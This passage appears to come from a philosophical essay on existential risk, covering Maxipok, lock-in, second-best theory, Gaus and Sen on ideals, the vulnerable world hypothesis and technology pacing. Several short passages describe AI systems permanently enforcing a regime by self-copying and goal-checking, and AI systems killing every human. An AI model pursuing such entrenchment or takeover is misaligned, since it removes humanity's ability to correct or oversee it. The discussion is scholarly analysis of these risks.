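The answer also depends on how likely the better future was. With a 5% chance of reaching it, the expected value would have been 14.5, and the constitution would have reduced it by only 31%. MacAskill estimates that a surviving humanity can expect 5–10% of the value of a best feasible future. If the right figure is 10%, a constitution that guarantees a value of 10 does not reduce expected value, although it permanently rules out anything better. It is then an enormous catastrophe if potential means the best future still open, but not a catastrophe if potential means expected value. Expected value is the better guide for someone deciding whether to sign the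 constitution, as long as the estimate includes the chance that later generations will improve their odds.

Greaves's objection about a small chance of escape applies here too. If people had a 1% chance of repealing the constitution and going on to the better future, the best remaining future would still have a value of 100, but the expected value would be only 10.9. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Such a regime seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent. On their definition, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe and then recover through an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. Greaves adds that nothing is ever strictly ruled out, because a random quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct humanity atom by atom.

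Greaves also considers judging events by their actual results. The constitution would then be a catastrophe only if humanity would otherwise have reached the better future, and nobody could find out whether it would have. Helping a stranger across the road could also be a catastrophe, if it changed which people were later born and so led to a permanent dictatorship. She finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong.

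### An ideal that nobody chooses

Suppose instead that there is no constitution. Every generation could pursue the better future, but each decides it is happy as it is, and this continues until humanity ends.

Whether falling permanently short counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which of two wordings in Bostrom's 2013 article is used. In his main definition, an existential risk threatens the "destruction" of humanity's potential, and a civilisation that falls short has not destroyed anything. Later he writes of a permanent and drastic "failure" to realise that potential, which does describe falling permanently short.

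Bostrom's four classes make the matter stranger, because a contented refusal of advanced technology counts as an existential catastrophe if people never acquire the ability, but not if they acquire it and leave it unused. People who never develop the technology fall under permanent stagnation. If they reach maturity and waste it, the result is a flawed realisation only if nobody could feasibly put it right, and these people could do so whenever they liked. Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature even if it doesn't use mature technology, as long as it could develop it easily and quickly.

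On Ord's definition, humanity's potential remains intact as long as the choice stays open. Ord has also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, which gives the same answer. Greaves objects that many of the outcomes people fear, such as a permanent dictatorship, are likely because humanity won't act that well.

If an existential catastrophe is defined as a loss of expected value, a loss can be too gradual to count as one. Suppose the chance that people will ever choose the better future falls by four percentage points a century for ten centuries, so that expected value falls by 3.6 points each century. The loss is 8% of the remaining value in the first century and 26% in the last. It never reaches half in any one century, although the total loss is 78%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge this difficulty and say that people think more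 naturally about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, it is clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

| Definition | Never possible | Ruled out by the constitution | Possible but never chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, "destruction" of potential | No | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, "failure" to realise potential | No | Yes | Yes |
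| Ord, with potential as the best future still open | No | Yes | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | No | Yes, if 78% is a large enough loss | No single event is large enough |
| Greaves | No | Yes, if 78% is a large enough loss | Only if never choosing counts as an event |

The last two columns describe equally valuable futures, so the label is a poor measure of how much humanity has lost. It does separate a loss that people could still prevent from one they couldn't.

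### Permanent losses that are too small to count

Some permanent losses could be very large without being existential catastrophes on any of these definitions. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had changes like these in mind when he questioned Bostrom's focus on existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, develops his objection into an argument against Maxipok.

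Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let b be a baseline action, such as wasting one's money, and x the action under consideration. If catastrophe has a value of zero, x changes expected value by

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the second its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs.

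For their world government, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse for good, the change is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Someone following Maxipok would count only the gain of 1, even though the world government would have to remove a 5% risk of extinction to break even. The problem gets worse with larger losses. If only losses of at least half the value count as existential catastrophes, someone following Maxipok would accept a permanent 40% loss to remove the same 1% risk, a net loss of 39 points.

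Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, but MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter claim that, in the decisions most important for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be near-best at reducing existential risk. A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises their argument, objected that they had changed the subject. The commenter argued that a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. Another commenter thought rival governments could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent.

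These are good reasons to keep Maxipok as a rough guide, particularly in diplomacy. But a government facing the choice in the example would choose wrongly if it followed Maxipok, and could find the right answer with a short calculation.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would almost always work if Dichotomy were true. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, the values of likely futures cluster near zero or near some very high value, and no action can move a future outside those clusters. Almost every permanent shortfall would then be either trivial or catastrophic.

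They find Dichotomy hard to believe, because a dictator who ruled for ever could make the future terrible, excellent or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. They also reject two defences of it, that surviving societies will converge on the good and that there is a low upper limit on how valuable the future can be.

A third defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than any other. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothetical best use "valorium" and considers whether it could produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of the other likely uses that do some good. If so, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium achieves almost nothing by comparison.

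Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that alone doesn't show that the future will be, because people may aim for the rare valuable ones, as engineers aim for aeroplanes that fly.

The evidence about pleasure is mixed. Perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasant feelings do the same. This suggests that extreme experiences are not vastly better than ordinary ones. But the pattern may hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby may be enormously better than eating ice cream.

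MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and three days of the best possible experience, with the rest of the ten years neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the ten good years are better must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. However, human intuition may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why humans feel terrible pain much more easily than comparable joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because people can learn little from imagining an experience nobody has had.

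### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose one group makes valorium with 30% of the resources and everyone else uses theirs a thousandth as well. On a scale where using everything for valorium has a value of 100, the future is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 30.07.

Raising the group's share by one percentage point would add about one point, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 0.3. People could therefore produce almost any value between zero and 100 by changing who controls what.

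One commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that dividing space among vast numbers of groups would support Dichotomy, because their differences would average out. Suppose all groups are the same size and each independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. The share making it would typically vary by about 14 percentage points with ten groups, but by only about half a point with ten thousand. Most surviving futures would then be about equally good, and avoiding extinction would matter most. But this argument holds only if nobody can change the 30%. A shared education, or a rule for deciding who gets to settle space, could make every group more or less likely to choose well.

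Uncertainty about Dichotomy also counts against it. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it's false, the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. She must then give at least a 30% chance to a value between 20 and 80, so she can't consider middling values very unlikely.

She could still act as if Dichotomy were true if much more would be at stake in that case. MacAskill and Assadi warn that it is hard to say where this reasoning should stop. If a view on which the best use is a thousand times better deserves extra weight, then so does one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion. Unless confidence in these views falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view always dominates, and the expected value has no finite limit.

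A weaker version of Dichotomy is more plausible. A commenter on the forum suggested that most of the things humanity could make permanent that would lead it away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value otherwise available, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. MacAskill's work with Moorhouse supports this. If value is a product of several factors, permanently holding one factor at 0.05 leaves at most 5% of the possible value, however well everything else goes. Protecting digital minds from permanent mistreatment could then count as reducing existential risk in Bostrom's sense. On strict theories of value, Maxipok may therefore recommend much of what MacAskill wants, though it would be harder to apply because so many mistakes would count as catastrophes.

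### Whether anything can stay fixed for so long

A society that rejects a better future every century can still choose one later, unless lock-in takes away the choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in as entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or one that leads inevitably to such a state. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, but they don't base this on a calculation.

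They describe two ways it could happen. The first depends on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. They cite Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman to argue that such a system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors may disagree with them, but a digital official can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare its goals with those of the original version.

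The other way is through space settlement. A star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer, because attackers would have to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever first claimed each system might then keep it forever. Earlier events could matter too, because a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AI developed in those years to make his rule permanent.

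Sceptics about persistence think that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. Suppose they are right, and a reform makes the future five points better at first, but the effect halves every ten thousand years. Averaged over a billion years, the improvement is only about 0.00007 points. Even a 1% chance that the full improvement lasts for the whole billion years would be worth 0.05 points, about 700 times as much, so almost all of the reform's long-term value comes from the small chance of lock-in.

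MacAskill and Assadi point out that this scepticism wouldn't support Maxipok anyway. If the effects of even a global dictatorship eventually fade, all that matters for the distant future is that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend would then lose its priority, because a society of AI systems that had killed every human would still count as a surviving civilisation.

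The case for lock-in by AI has weaknesses too. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that an AI ruler would keep learning, and that new evidence could change its plans and even how it interprets the wording of its goals. Rational agents also sometimes have reason to act at random, which might occasionally give their subjects a chance to escape. Even small risks add up over such long periods. To have better than even odds of lasting a billion years, a regime would need its chance of breaking down in any century to be below about one in 14 million. Copies and backups might make the risk that low, but nobody has kept a digital system serving its purpose for even one century.

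### A fair and modest billion years

The hardest test of Bostrom's definition is Cremer and Kemp's sustainable and equitable billion years, which count as permanent stagnation however well people live.

Bostrom can reply that he calls it "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad", and gives the example of one that prevents something worse. This reply protects the definition but weakens the case for Maxipok, because a rule for avoiding existential catastrophes is useful only if they are nearly always bad. It also doesn't defend his further claim that stagnation is about as serious as extinction.

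A better reply is that the society probably wouldn't stay as it was. Bostrom thinks technology is less likely to remain at one level over longer periods, since humanity will eventually either advance or collapse. His example of a lasting plateau is a global regime that blocks change, perhaps with constant surveillance and drugs that alter people's brains. Cremer and Kemp's society is supposed to be fair, so it would have to stay at one level without such methods. This makes their example less likely, but doesn't show that it would be a catastrophe if it happened.

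He also notes that the brightening Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A society without the technology to leave would then die out, and Bostrom would call its extinction premature because the society had never reached technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a billion good years is long enough for any species. That answer fails on the total view, because far more people could have lived elsewhere. Someone who doesn't think adding happy people makes the world better could reasonably accept it.

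Bostrom tries to show that people who aren't utilitarians also have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project that includes justice, peace, art, knowledge and the lives of their grandchildren. This is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but a fair and modest society would continue most of that project and might do better on justice and peace than the world does now. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future births. Her reasons don't apply to a billion years of decent lives. Agreement that extinction is terrible is therefore weak evidence that people would, or should, feel the same about stagnation.

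Cremer and Kemp conclude that researchers should study the risks of extinction and global disaster separately from "existential ethics", the study of which kinds of society are good or bad. For existential ethics, they suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories reject, since people will agree on those more easily than on humanity's potential. Separating the two fields would work well for asteroids and pandemics, which people can study without agreeing on what kind of future to aim for. But a government couldn't keep them separate when deciding whether to accept a world state that removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently reduces freedom, because the decision depends on how much that freedom is worth.

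## Whether an ideal that may be out of reach should guide action

Economists showed in the 1950s that bringing about as many features of an ideal society as possible can leave people worse off than ignoring those features. It may therefore be a poor strategy for someone who doubts that humanity will ever reach the best future but still wants to get as near to it as possible.

### The theorem of the second best

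In standard economic theory, if a long list of conditions holds, markets use resources efficiently, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. For example, no firm can have the power to set its own prices, and no tax can distort what people buy. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theorem of the second best states that when one of these conditions cannot be met, satisfying the rest may make things worse. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which criticises how economists use the theorem, notes that violating another condition can even improve things.

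*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) gives the example of a small country that makes one good and imports two others. Ideally it would have no tariffs, but it can't remove the tariff on one of the imports. For instance, the country might bake its own bread and have to keep a tariff on coffee, so people buy too little coffee and too much bread. If the other import is sugar, which people take with coffee, the country should subsidise it, because cheap sugar leads them to buy more coffee. If the other import is butter, which people eat with bread, the country should tax it more heavily than coffee, because expensive butter leads them to buy less bread. If the other import competes with both bread and coffee, the best tariff on it is somewhere between zero and the tariff on coffee. Free trade in the other import is the wrong policy in all three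 cases, although it would be right if the country could also remove the coffee tariff.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied that people who don't know which way to depart from the ideal rule should stick to it. Suppose the damage a policy does grows with the square of its distance from the best available policy, and the coffee tariff has moved the best policy one unit up or down, with equal probability. Sticking to the ideal rule then does 1 unit of damage for certain. Moving up one unit does no damage if the guess is right and 2² = 4 units if it is wrong, or 2 on average. Lipsey answers that damage needn't grow this way. In his own example, the damage eventually grows more slowly as tariffs rise, and a guess can then be better than the ideal rule. Lipsey argues in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) that a policy's effect on welfare depends on its context. Ng's reply is therefore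 a reasonable defence of following an ideal when departures from it are small, but a poor one when they are large.

Lipsey also doubts that economists can find general rules for improving an economy piece by piece, though he thinks they can answer narrower questions, such as how to cut pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost. He argues that when firms are inventing new technology, nobody can define an efficient use of resources until the results are known. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an ideal future to guide action, since reaching it would take far more invention than economists usually consider.

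### An example with three institutions

The theorem concerns economic efficiency, but *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it also bears on which moral principles people should adopt. The same pattern can appear wherever institutions depend on one another. Suppose a society may or may not have each of three institutions: a guaranteed income for everyone, machines that do all the jobs, and schools that teach people to live well without work. The table lists them in that order, with 1 for an institution the society has and 0 for one it lacks. The values are invented.

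| Arrangement | What life is like | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Much as it is today | 50 |
| 100 | People have an income and still work | 60 |
| 010 | Machines take the jobs and people lose their wages | 40 |
| 001 | Schools prepare people for leisure, but they still have to work | 45 |
| 110 | People are comfortable but don't know what to do with themselves | 55 |
| 101 | People have an income, but too few learn to do the necessary jobs | 50 |
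| 011 | People have no wages and no skills with which to earn any | 30 |
| 111 | People have an income and know how to enjoy their freedom | 100 |

If this society could never have the guaranteed income, adopting both of the other institutions would give it the worst result in the table, 30. It would do best by adopting neither and staying at 50.

If the society can have all three, reformers who make one change at a time, and only when it helps, will introduce the income and reach 60. Then they will stop, because adding the machines alone would lower the value to 55 and adding the schools alone would lower it to 50, even though adding both would raise it to 100. Popper's piecemeal reform risks stopping early in this way.

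### Comparing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks political philosophers spend too much effort describing a perfectly just society. In a 2006 essay reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, he argues that such a description is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing two imperfect societies.

A description of the ideal isn't sufficient because a society can fall short of it in many ways. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes wealth unfairly, and the description doesn't show how to weigh these faults. Counting the differences from the ideal doesn't help either. In the table, arrangements one change away from the ideal have an average value of 45, those two changes away average about 48, and today's society, three changes away, is worth 50. On average, then, value falls as society approaches the ideal and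 rises only when society reaches it.

Sen argues that a description of the ideal isn't necessary because people can compare two things without knowing the best of their kind. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to find out whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country if everyone were insured. The second would still be far from perfect, but it would be more just.

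People may also never agree on the ideal. Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a good claim, and people may still disagree about which claim is strongest even after careful thought. Yet the same people can agree that torture and famine are unjust.

Sen's method wouldn't necessarily leave the reformers at 60, because anyone who compared that society with the one worth 100 would prefer the second. But somebody has to think of the better society before anyone can compare it with the present one, and describing ideals is one way to do that. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that philosophers should give priority to changes that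 make societies more just. This seems fair for Sen's insurance example, where people understand both options well, but they understand a society without work much less well.

### Gaus on nearby and distant societies

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that people can reliably predict only how societies similar to their own would work. In a later reply to critics, Gaus (2018) explains that there are many possible societies and that the institutions within each affect one another. If a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote could run each of ten areas of life, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and people have experienced very few of them.

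His own example is a society, worth 50, in which officials decide on public goods such as roads and markets decide everything else. Its ideal, worth 100, is a form of socialism in which people vote on public goods, incomes and jobs. Letting people vote on public goods alone would bring the society closer to this ideal but lower its value to 40, because the rich might control the votes. Putting officials in charge of incomes would raise its value to 60 but move it further from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". In a passage quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), he contrasts "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" with the pursuit of an ideal. He thinks an ideal gives significant guidance only if people sometimes give up such improvements to follow it.

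Uncertainty can make that cost far too high. In the three-institution example, nobody has ever raised a generation that did no necessary work, and such people might prove unable to govern themselves or control the machines. Suppose the ideal has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 20. Its expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28,

so staying at 60 is much better. Trying for the ideal would be worthwhile only if its chance of working were above 50%. Someone who cared only about maximising the chance of an ideal society would try anyway, because staying put gives no chance at all.

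Gaus thinks people know too little to justify even the 10% figure. He considers probabilities useful for nearby societies, but thinks people have only hunches and hopes about distant ones. They will also learn as they go, so the ideal may look different when they get closer, and they may even discover that they have passed it.

Gaus's argument goes too far if it means that people know nothing useful about societies very different from their own. Someone who had never seen a country without smallpox could still be confident that eliminating the disease would be an improvement. Predicting how a dozen new institutions would work together is much harder, so the argument is strongest for ideals that depend on such combinations.

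The dilemma also depends on how people judge which societies are similar. Gaus shows that someone who sees a society with official control of incomes as lying between the present one and the ideal could accept the improvement to 60 as progress. He therefore recommends an open society in which people with different ideals learn from one another's discoveries. People with radically different views may dismiss each other as mad, but ideas can still pass between them through people who talk to both sides.

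An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, gives a historical case of The Choice. Revolutionary socialists fought the reforms that led to European social democracy because they feared the reforms would work and leave workers content with a still unjust system. In the three-institution example, this would mean opposing the guaranteed income because people at 60 might refuse to drop to 55 on the way to 100. The fear is reasonable, but without the income the society would still be three changes from its ideal instead of two.

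### What an ideal can add

John Rawls, whose theory of justice Sen and Gaus both criticise, thought that people need an idea of a just society to know what reforms should aim at. He wanted a "realistic utopia", a just society that human beings could sustain. Gaus reports that, after the Holocaust, Rawls feared that if such a society were impossible, people might conclude that power and coercion must always govern politics. Learning which society is the best available wouldn't relieve this fear, since that society might still be terrible.

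A. John Simmons defends Rawls's approach in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argues that people should judge a reform by whether it helps a society eventually become fully just, as well as by what it achieves now. A climber who wants to reach the top of Everest can't choose her path only by asking which nearby peak is higher. Wiens (2014) describes a similar view, in which ideals are targets that people may approach in small steps, and can help determine how to judge the reforms along the way. Rawls also required the steps to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, so his approach doesn't permit the atrocities that Popper and Berlin feared.

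If the reformers at 60 knew that the ideal would be worth 100, Simmons's advice would clearly be right. If the values are amounts per year, they would lose 5 points by spending one year at 55, then gain 40 points every year after that, compared with staying at 60.

An ideal can also be useful when it will probably fail. Suppose the reformers could raise the value from 60 to 63 by banning the machines for ever. In a simple comparison of the two societies, 63 is better. But suppose that without the ban, later generations will find out whether the ideal works, and will adopt it only if it does. Leaving the choice open then has an expected value of

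0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64,

so the permanent improvement would be a mistake. Sen could reach the same answer by comparing whole futures instead of societies at one moment, but he would then need some idea of what the distant society might be worth. He wouldn't need a blueprint. It would be enough to know that something much better might be possible, which is also the thought behind MacAskill's viatopia.

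### Reversible and permanent steps

The expected value of 28 is correct only if a society that tries the ideal can never go back. If it can return to 60 after a failure, trying the ideal also has a long-run expected value of 64. A failed attempt would still lose 5 + 40 + 5 = 50 points if each change takes a year, because the society would spend one year at 55, one at 20 and another at 55 before it got back to 60. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth making if people expect the society to last at least 13 years.

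The society has to be able to undo a failed attempt fairly reliably. If a failed attempt has more than a one-in-nine chance of trapping the society at 20, staying at 60 is better however long the society lasts. A generation educated only for leisure might not know how to do the old jobs, so changing the law back might not be enough to undo the attempt.

Good predictions can make up for the lack of a way back. If people could know for certain whether the ideal would work before they committed to it, they would adopt it only when it did, and the expected value would again be 64. A test that is right 90% of the time wouldn't achieve this. Of a hundred ideals like this one, ten would work and nine of those would pass the test, but nine of the ninety that don't work would pass too. A favourable result would therefore raise the chance of success only to 50%, which makes going ahead as good as staying.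 A trial in one town might be less accurate still, because the town could rely on doctors and engineers from places where people still worked.

Rawls and Simmons are therefore right that an ideal can guide people past a merely adequate society when people can undo their mistakes or judge that ideal well. When people can do neither, Gaus is right that they should take the local improvement. For choices like extending medical insurance, Sen is right that people don't need an ideal, as long as the improvement doesn't prevent a better one.

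Gaus describes a manufacturer that has most of its researchers make small improvements to a product and a few try radical new designs. A society could do much the same by letting some communities experiment while the rest improve what they have. But some experiments can't be scrapped like a failed product design. For example, nobody could recall probes already on their way to billions of galaxies.

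## Whether beneficial technology can be had without the dangers

Inventions are hard to take back, because a government that dismantles a bomb can't make everyone forget how to build one. If the knowledge needed for a great future could also be used to destroy humanity, people may have to either accept that danger or give up that future.

One argument that the benefits and dangers are inseparable is that technology gives people control over matter and energy, which they can use to build or to destroy. Armstrong and Sandberg's launchers for sending probes to other galaxies are an extreme example. A 30-gram replicator moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about four megatons of TNT, some 260 times the Hiroshima bomb, so anyone who could settle the galaxies this way could also flatten a city. Closer to the present, a machine that makes DNA for vaccine research can also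 make it for a weapon. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six, so on his estimates nearly all the danger comes from what people do.

These examples show that some technologies are dangerous, but others, such as air filters, are of little use to an attacker. People might still be able to develop the safe technologies without the dangerous ones, or at least have defences ready before the dangerous ones arrive.

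### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

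His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He sets the bar for devastation far below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world income lasting over a decade.

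| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Whichever side launches its nuclear missiles first survives |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Global warming is several times worse than it really is |
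| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

The last type is more realistic than its example. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The earlier calculations showing that an atomic explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere could have contained a similar mistake.

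Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. This seems fair, because although people haven't invented a black ball so far, that mainly suggests black balls are rare among the kinds of inventions people have already made. It is weaker evidence about inventions that give people far greater powers.

### Why the remedies are dangerous

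Bostrom turns to mass surveillance and strong global institutions because he thinks nothing less would protect against most vulnerabilities. Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If a single attack could kill billions, the police would have to miss fewer than about one attempt in 11,500 to have a better than even chance of stopping them all.

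Building such a system would take years, but the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build the surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would already make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch it on. Surveillance could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone show that there was a better way. He also says a single dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control, legitimate or not.

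Surveillance might also make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with great power over their own people. So the remedy is also a technology whose benefits are hard to separate from its dangers. Bostrom says the possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason in favour of such systems, but he doesn't judge whether they would be good overall.

### Choosing the order of inventions

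A less drastic approach is "differential technological development", Bostrom's principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would also have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines for making it.

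Shortening the time between a new weapon and the defence against it can reduce the danger even if every possible technology will be invented eventually. Suppose the defence arrives twenty years after the weapon, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in each of those years. The total risk is then about 33%. If researchers shorten the gap to five years, it falls to about 10%. But they need some idea of which inventions are dangerous before anyone makes them. A defence must also be possible, and Bostrom doubts that one is possible against every weapon.

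Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea, "defensive acceleration", in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He favours technologies that make defending easier than attacking without giving control to a central authority. Clean indoor air, for example, would make engineered diseases spread less easily, and secure software would limit what hackers could do. Where this approach works, it is much more attractive than mass surveillance because nobody needs to watch what everyone else is doing. However, these defences would not protect people from the home-made nuclear bombs that Bostrom imagines.

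Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that people should give up research that is too dangerous, which he called "relinquishment". He was most worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories.

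Bostrom accepts giving up particular lines of research but rejects giving up technology in general. He thinks stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and, by his definition, would itself be an existential catastrophe. Joy's proposal was more limited, so the main objection to it is practical. The same biology may be needed to cure diseases and to create them, and a ban works only if the countries most tempted to cheat also obey it.

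### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that people can do little to change. Cremer and Kemp find this view throughout research on existential risk. Bostrom has conjectured that unless technological development stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Other writers argue that military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them a large advantage.

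Cremer and Kemp reply that people have often made choices about technology. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in cities full of poor people looking for work. Cremer and Kemp also ask how researchers could know, decades before a technology exists, whether it will be dangerous, and why carefully speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide would be easier than banning the worst.

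A ban on a dangerous technology is easier to understand and to check than a schedule for developing it. But both require a government to identify the dangerous technology first. The two approaches also overlap, because a ban that eventually fails still delays the technology.

Cremer and Kemp's example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, and a 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques. The convention seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging, but restraint was relatively easy in this case because rainmaking is an unreliable weapon. The convention also left peaceful uses legal, and several countries still seed clouds.

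Biological weapons are a harder test of whether bans work. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, which Joy cited as a precedent, and an international treaty banned these weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections, so its failure doesn't show that a ban with inspections would fail.

People have been much better at limiting the spread and use of nuclear weapons than at preventing their invention. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on chain reactions, but the United States still built the bomb. Many of the scientists who had justified their work by the danger from Germany continued after Germany's defeat. There were about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

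A list of famous weapons probably makes restraint look rarer than it is, because weapons that nobody pursued don't become famous. Still, none of these cases shows that states can give up something that would make them both much richer and much stronger.

### Risks over time and risks at each step

Whether slowing technology down makes people safer depends on what kind of risk they face. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes "state risk", which people face for as long as they stay at a given level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. Two countries that keep nuclear missiles aimed at each other face a state risk every year. The first atomic bomb test carried a transition risk, the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that risk ended with the test.

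Suppose humanity has ten risky inventions ahead, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first use it, and that living with existing weapons adds a risk of 0.05% a year. If the inventions take a century, the chance of surviving them all is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If they take two centuries, it falls to 82%, because people live with the existing weapons for longer. Going slowly is better only if the extra time for testing cuts the risk of each invention by about half.

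*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. In its main scenario, catastrophe has a probability of 75%, and state risk and transition risk contribute equally, so the chance of surviving each is 50%. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything useful in the extra time, the chance of surviving the state risk would fall from 50% to 25%, and the chance of surviving both would fall from 25% to 12.5%. But researchers would have more time to study safety, so a slower pace might still be better.

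### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

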